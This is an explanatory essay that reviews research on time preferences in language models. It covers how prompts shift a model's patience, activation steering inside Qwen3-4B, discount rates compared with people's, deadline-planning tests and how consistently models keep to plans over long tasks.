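A model's answers depend heavily on its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave several models choices adapted from experiments on people, with prompts that encouraged them to think about either the future or the present. It defines a model's manipulability as the difference between its time preferences under the two kinds of prompt. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future. The two models only partly adapted their choices to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that handled the prompts correctly also tended to favour the future when they decided for themselves as AI systems.

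If one prompt can make a model patient and another impatient, its answers to a neutral prompt may reflect a default setting more than a lasting goal. People's answers also change with the wording, as Read and colleagues found when they showed participants interest rates. But a person has the same bills and plans whichever version of a question they see.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the source of short-term and long-term preferences inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model that processes text through a series of layers. They copied internal activity from a run with one prompt into a run with another and checked whether the model's choice changed. They also trained simple classifiers to detect the preference from the activity alone. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35,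 and the best classifier was right 99.2% of the time.

In these layers, the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. It turns this ordering into a preference for one of the two options between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Classifiers could also use these layers to detect how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so the layers are not specific to time.

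Adding a fixed pattern of activity to layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and the opposite pattern made short-term answers more likely. At higher strengths, the model's writing got worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it does show that researchers can shift a model's apparent patience without making the model more capable.

On a questionnaire psychologists use with people, the language models had a daily discount rate (k) below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. Under the hyperbolic formula, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to such a model but only about $72 to the average person in the comparison. Writing out its reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less patient, but it made an 8-billion-parameter version more patient. The researchers describe the first effect as greater present bias, but the questionnaire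 only compares immediate payments with delayed ones, so the effect could equally be steeper discounting in general.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested another kind of coherence, whether a model fits its choice to a deadline. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. If an investor needs the money within one to five years, only the first option can help. The 4-billion-parameter model still chose the second about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference had stayed stable when the order changed, so a stable preference did not guarantee sensible planning.

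Of the 30 models given this test, only advanced commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This fits the view that more capable models plan more coherently. But the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons, and a correct choice about a deadline is not evidence that a model would keep to its plan.

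### Whose patience the answers show

Most models in *EconEvals* had overall rates between about 4% and 8%, while the median German adult in the study by Dohmen and colleagues demanded at least 27.5%. This does not show that the models care more about the future. A model has no living expenses and does not spend the $100. It learned to write by predicting human text, which includes financial advice and textbook exercises on interest, and its developers then trained it to be helpful. A good adviser who knows nothing about a client might reasonably apply an ordinary market interest rate, which would produce rates like those of the models.

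Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations also suggest that it was thinking about a typical user. In one of its 20 answers to the same question, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It explained that the user might face unexpected expenses, that the payer might default, and that keeping track of a future payment was too much trouble for $5. These are considerations about a person's life, though such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer.

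Fish and colleagues tested whether the assumed user affected the answers by adding one of 36 names to the prompt. Across six models, differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in interest rates, and the names had no significant overall effect. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave answers that differed with the gender the name suggested. The difference was in the same direction as the one between men and women in the Global Preference Survey, so the model may have learned it from text about people. The other models' stable answers show that their results are repeatable, but a name is weak evidence of how badly someone needs money.

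### Keeping to a plan over a long task

*EconEvals* also includes tasks in which a model's own actions have consequences. In one, a model had 100 rounds to find the best way to spend an equipment budget without knowing how useful each item was. Each round was a new conversation in which the model could look up its earlier purchases and read its own notes. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest version, the highest of the eight models that did the task. It had demanded more interest than any other model for waits of a month, six months and a year. This model could therefore work towards a goal for 100 rounds despite giving impatient answers about money, although one model proves little about the general relation.

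Success on such a task does not show time consistency. A direct test would have a model choose in advance between a modest result halfway through a long project and a better one at the end. When the modest result was close, the model would choose again, with the same instructions and no relevant new facts. Researchers would have to repeat the project many times to distinguish a regular tendency to switch to the earlier result from random error.

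Error-incoherence would not identify which models reverse their plans. A model that abandoned its plan at the same point in every run would count as perfectly coherent, because its outcomes would not vary. The measure would also make a model look incoherent if it chose a different plan in each run, even if it always carried that plan out.

Forgetting could also produce apparent reversals, since a model that loses track of its notes may abandon a plan without preferring the earlier reward. To check for this, researchers could remind the model of its original plan just before it decides again, in a random half of the runs. If the reminder eliminated most reversals, forgetting would be a better explanation than present bias, and a more capable model might keep to its plans simply because it takes better notes.
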